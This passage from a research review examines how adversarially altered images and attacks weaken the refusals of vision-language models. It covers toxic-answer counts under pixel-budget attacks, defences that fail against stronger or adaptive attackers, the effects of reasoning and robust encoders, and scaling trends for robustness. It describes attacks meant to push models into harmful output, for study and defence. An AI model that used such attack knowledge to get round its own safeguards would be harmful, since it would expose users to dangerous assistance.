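| Robustly pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
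| Robustly pretrained encoder, adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best model kept 47% of its caption score and 61% of its accuracy on questions, up from nearly nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the pessimist's expectation that more training on the full input would add little protection. Training used a budget of only 4/255, yet the model also resisted changes twice that size. Even so, an attacker who could make refusals fail as often as these captions and answers did could easily get harmful help.

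The encoder's initial training mattered most. The robust image classifier had learned only to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, and it did worse than FARE. The successful encoders had trained on adversarially altered images paired with captions, so they produced robust vectors that a language model could use.

Adversarial instruction tuning trains the projection layer and the language model together on attacked pictures. With a robust encoder, it raised question-answering accuracy under attack by about four points. With ordinary CLIP, it gave no protection and nearly halved the caption score on unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues also found that it failed with ordinary CLIP, and describe the resulting model as completely crashed. A plausible reason is that a small change to the picture can replace nearly all the useful information in CLIP's vectors, which leaves the language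 model little to base a correct answer on.

Adding adversarial training to the earlier stage, which trains only the projection layer, made almost no difference. Updating the encoder during instruction tuning lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, so Malik and colleagues recommend leaving a robust encoder unchanged during that stage.

Other tests confirm that the weakness lies mainly in the encoder. Pictures altered to fool a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP cut its score on one set of captions from 126.5 to 2.0. A model with the same language model but a robust encoder scored 109.8 on those pictures and 110.4 on the originals. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a company uses may therefore have to guess. But adding a robust encoder alongside the old one doesn't provide this protection. In a weaker attack at 8/255, a model with only a robust encoder scored 75.6 on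 the same captions, while a model with both encoders scored 10.9.

Robust encoders also have weaknesses that average scores don't show. Malik and colleagues tested captioning on photographs with reduced contrast. Between the mildest and most severe reductions, the caption score fell by 31% with ordinary CLIP and by 95% with the robustly pretrained encoder. Fog had a similar effect, though the robust encoder handled some other problems better, such as heavy JPEG compression. The best robust model was also worse at reading text in unaltered pictures, correctly answering 36.3% of questions about it, compared with 42.9% for ordinary CLIP. Both weaknesses could matter for refusal, since honest users send poor photographs and whether a request is harmful sometimes depends on a label in the picture.

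### Harmful output

Besides describing pictures correctly, a model has to keep refusing harmful text requests no matter what picture comes with them. Malik and colleagues came closest to testing this by repeating the kind of attack that Qi and colleagues had used on early models. They paired altered pictures with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and counted the answers that an automated classifier judged toxic.

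| Encoder and training | Toxic answers at 16/255 | Toxic answers at 64/255 | Toxic answers at 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Robustly pretrained encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Robustly pretrained encoder, adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range, the best model gave about a third as many toxic answers as the ordinary one. It still gave far fewer when the attacker could change each value by half its range. None of the training had targeted this kind of attack, so some of the robustness learned from captions and questions carries over to safety.

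It is unclear how much of the attack's effect the training removed, because the comparison doesn't include unaltered pictures. Some of the 196 toxic answers might have appeared without any attack. The counts are also only lower bounds on how many toxic answers the worst possible picture could produce. A budget of 64/255 allows every change that 16/255 allows, so the most harmful picture can't be less harmful at the larger budget. Yet the ordinary model gave fewer toxic answers at 64/255, so the attack must have missed the worst pictures there and may have missed them elsewhere. As in the early experiments, the test measured toxic language, which is not the same as usable help with a crime.

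### Defences that weakened under stronger tests

The strength of the attack can affect the result as much as the choice of defence. With the budget fixed at 8/255, FARE's average caption score was 39.0 under a single attack and 13.0 under the stronger combination in the table above. The best model's score fell from 65.3 to 43.5. A better attack could lower it further, so 43.5 is an upper bound on that model's worst-case score.

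Defences that take less computation than training lost more of their apparent benefit. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary models became more robust when the prompt warned that the picture might have been altered. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger attack and found that the warnings helped ordinary models only marginally. Tramèr's check of published detectors had also suggested that they were less effective than they appeared.

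Adding random noise to the picture before the model reads it did much better. It raised ordinary LLaVA's performance on altered pictures from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and largely preserved its performance on unaltered ones. The attackers knew the model's weights, and in one test they also prepared for noise by averaging over many noisy copies. Noise seems to work because CLIP's vectors for altered pictures are unstable. With noise, their cosine similarity to the vectors for the original pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little room to raise it.

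However, Malik and colleagues say that this does not protect against fully adaptive white-box attackers, who tailor the attack to the complete defence. Using a single noisy copy also provides no guarantee, unlike randomized smoothing. Noise may still be worth adding against attackers who don't know about it, but a developer should not rely on it to make refusal robust.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computation on each answer by reasoning at length before it replies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that more reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models to zero in most settings. Altered pictures were an exception. The team tested these with Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard chatbot.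 The same pictures had misled GPT-4V 45% of the time.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these pictures misled OpenAI's o1 46% of the time at first and still 39% of the time at the largest amount of reasoning reported. This was a fairly weak attack, because the attackers had no access to o1 and had not designed the pictures for it. The task was to name the object in the picture and did not involve a harmful request.

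McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps only when the model can already partly interpret an attacked image. They compared three versions of LLaVA with different amounts of adversarial training. In the table, the attacked score is the average of caption scores and question-answering accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last two columns show how accurately each model names the objects in Attack-Bard images without and with written reasoning.

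| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked score at 4/255 | Original Attack-Bard pictures | Altered Attack-Bard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | none | 1.0 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 with FARE | brief retraining of the encoder | 20.1 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA, from Wang and colleagues | encoder from the start, then instruction tuning | 61.5 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

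On the altered pictures, only the two robust models improved significantly by McDonald and colleagues' standard. But the ordinary model named 13 more of the 200 pictures correctly, not many fewer than the robust models' 19 and 22. The altered pictures were also no harder for Δ²LLaVA than the originals, so its gain shows that reasoning helps it name objects but is little evidence about whether reasoning helps it resist an attack. Results for two much larger models without adversarial training fit the hypothesis better. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model from 27.0% to 27.5%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.0% to 18.0%.

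The contrast was clearer in white-box attacks at 16/255, where the attacker tried to force a chosen reply while the model had an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. The instruction made Δ²LLaVA much less likely to give the chosen reply, made almost no difference with FARE, and did not stop the attack on ordinary LLaVA. The test was small, with one picture and two runs per condition, but it used the kind of standing instruction that a developer could add.

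In a larger test at 64/255, the prompt included a correct description of the picture and an instruction to trust the description if the two conflicted. Repeating the description five times lengthened the average successful search from 25 steps to 63 for Δ²LLaVA, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. This slowed attackers but did not stop them. It also requires a correct description in advance, which a chat assistant does not have when a stranger sends it a picture.

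The changes that fooled Δ²LLaVA were also easier for people to understand. To make it call a football a cube, the attack had to make the ball look more like a cube. If the same held for harmful pictures, an attacker might have to make a bomb look like a cake, and the model would then probably give a cake recipe rather than instructions for a bomb. This would help when the harm depends on the picture, but less when the text already contains the harmful request and the attacker only needs the picture to disrupt the refusal.

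McDonald and colleagues also gave a robust encoder to InternVL 3.5, a newer open model trained to reason at length. Thousands of words of reasoning then improved its accuracy on the altered pictures substantially, but had helped little with the original encoder. The retraining ran on a single machine with four graphics processors, so a large developer could easily afford to try it. The researchers don't recommend it for every model, because adversarial training can reduce performance on ordinary pictures.

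The models in these experiments are well behind those now in use, and o1 dates from 2024. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra do concern refusal, but they don't give the worst-case rate. A closer test would fix a budget, let a white-box attacker alter the picture or sound in each harmful request, and measure how often the model gave usable help. It would also measure over-refusal on similar harmless requests. The result would still be only a lower bound on worst-case compliance for that budget.

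### Whether scale will close the gap

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from about 42% in 2018 (Tsipras and colleagues) to a new record of 74% in 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues). The 2024 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images and still misclassified roughly a quarter of attacked photographs, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

To see how much further scale could go, they trained networks of many sizes and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

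loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however large they get. More realistic artificial pictures reduce E without eliminating it. The fit predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, about the level at which people still agree with the original labels. Reaching it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their best network. By their estimate, that is some 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the graphics processors then available.

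This forecast was for the training methods of 2024, and Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would depend more on better methods than on larger budgets. Two of them later worked both with Wang on adversarial pretraining and with McDonald on reasoning. The gains from robust encoders suggest that they were right to change the method, though captions differ too much from CIFAR-10 labels to compare the results directly.

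More ordinary training data seems to improve robustness only slowly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They attacked the models with black-box changes that had no size limit, such as coloured shapes laid over a photograph, blur and changes of artistic style. On average, attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often on models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points less often on models ten times as large. Larger models also tended to have more data, so these two effects partly overlap.

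The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%, was trained on a carefully selected dataset less than a hundredth the size of the largest. Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained a network on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The retrained network could handle new shapes but not new colours, which suggests that training on known attacks may not protect against new ones.

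For text, there is some evidence that robustness takes a smaller share of training computation as models grow. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed published data on adversarial training for eight language-model classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, mainly on spam recognition, and registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The computation needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation to reach the same attack success rate. This computation fell from about 0.3% of that used for the original training in the smallest model to 0.03% in the largest.

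If this held for multimodal assistants, developers could give them much more adversarial training than the small models in these experiments received. But spam classification has only two possible labels, and a 10% attack success rate would be far too high for weapon recipes. The defence also trained against the same kind of attack that Canale used to measure success, and the attacker's effort stayed fixed as the models grew. The study that produced the original data found that, for a model of a given size, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders. Even if a larger model takes more computation to attack, its developer may still fall behind if attackers' computing budgets grow faster.
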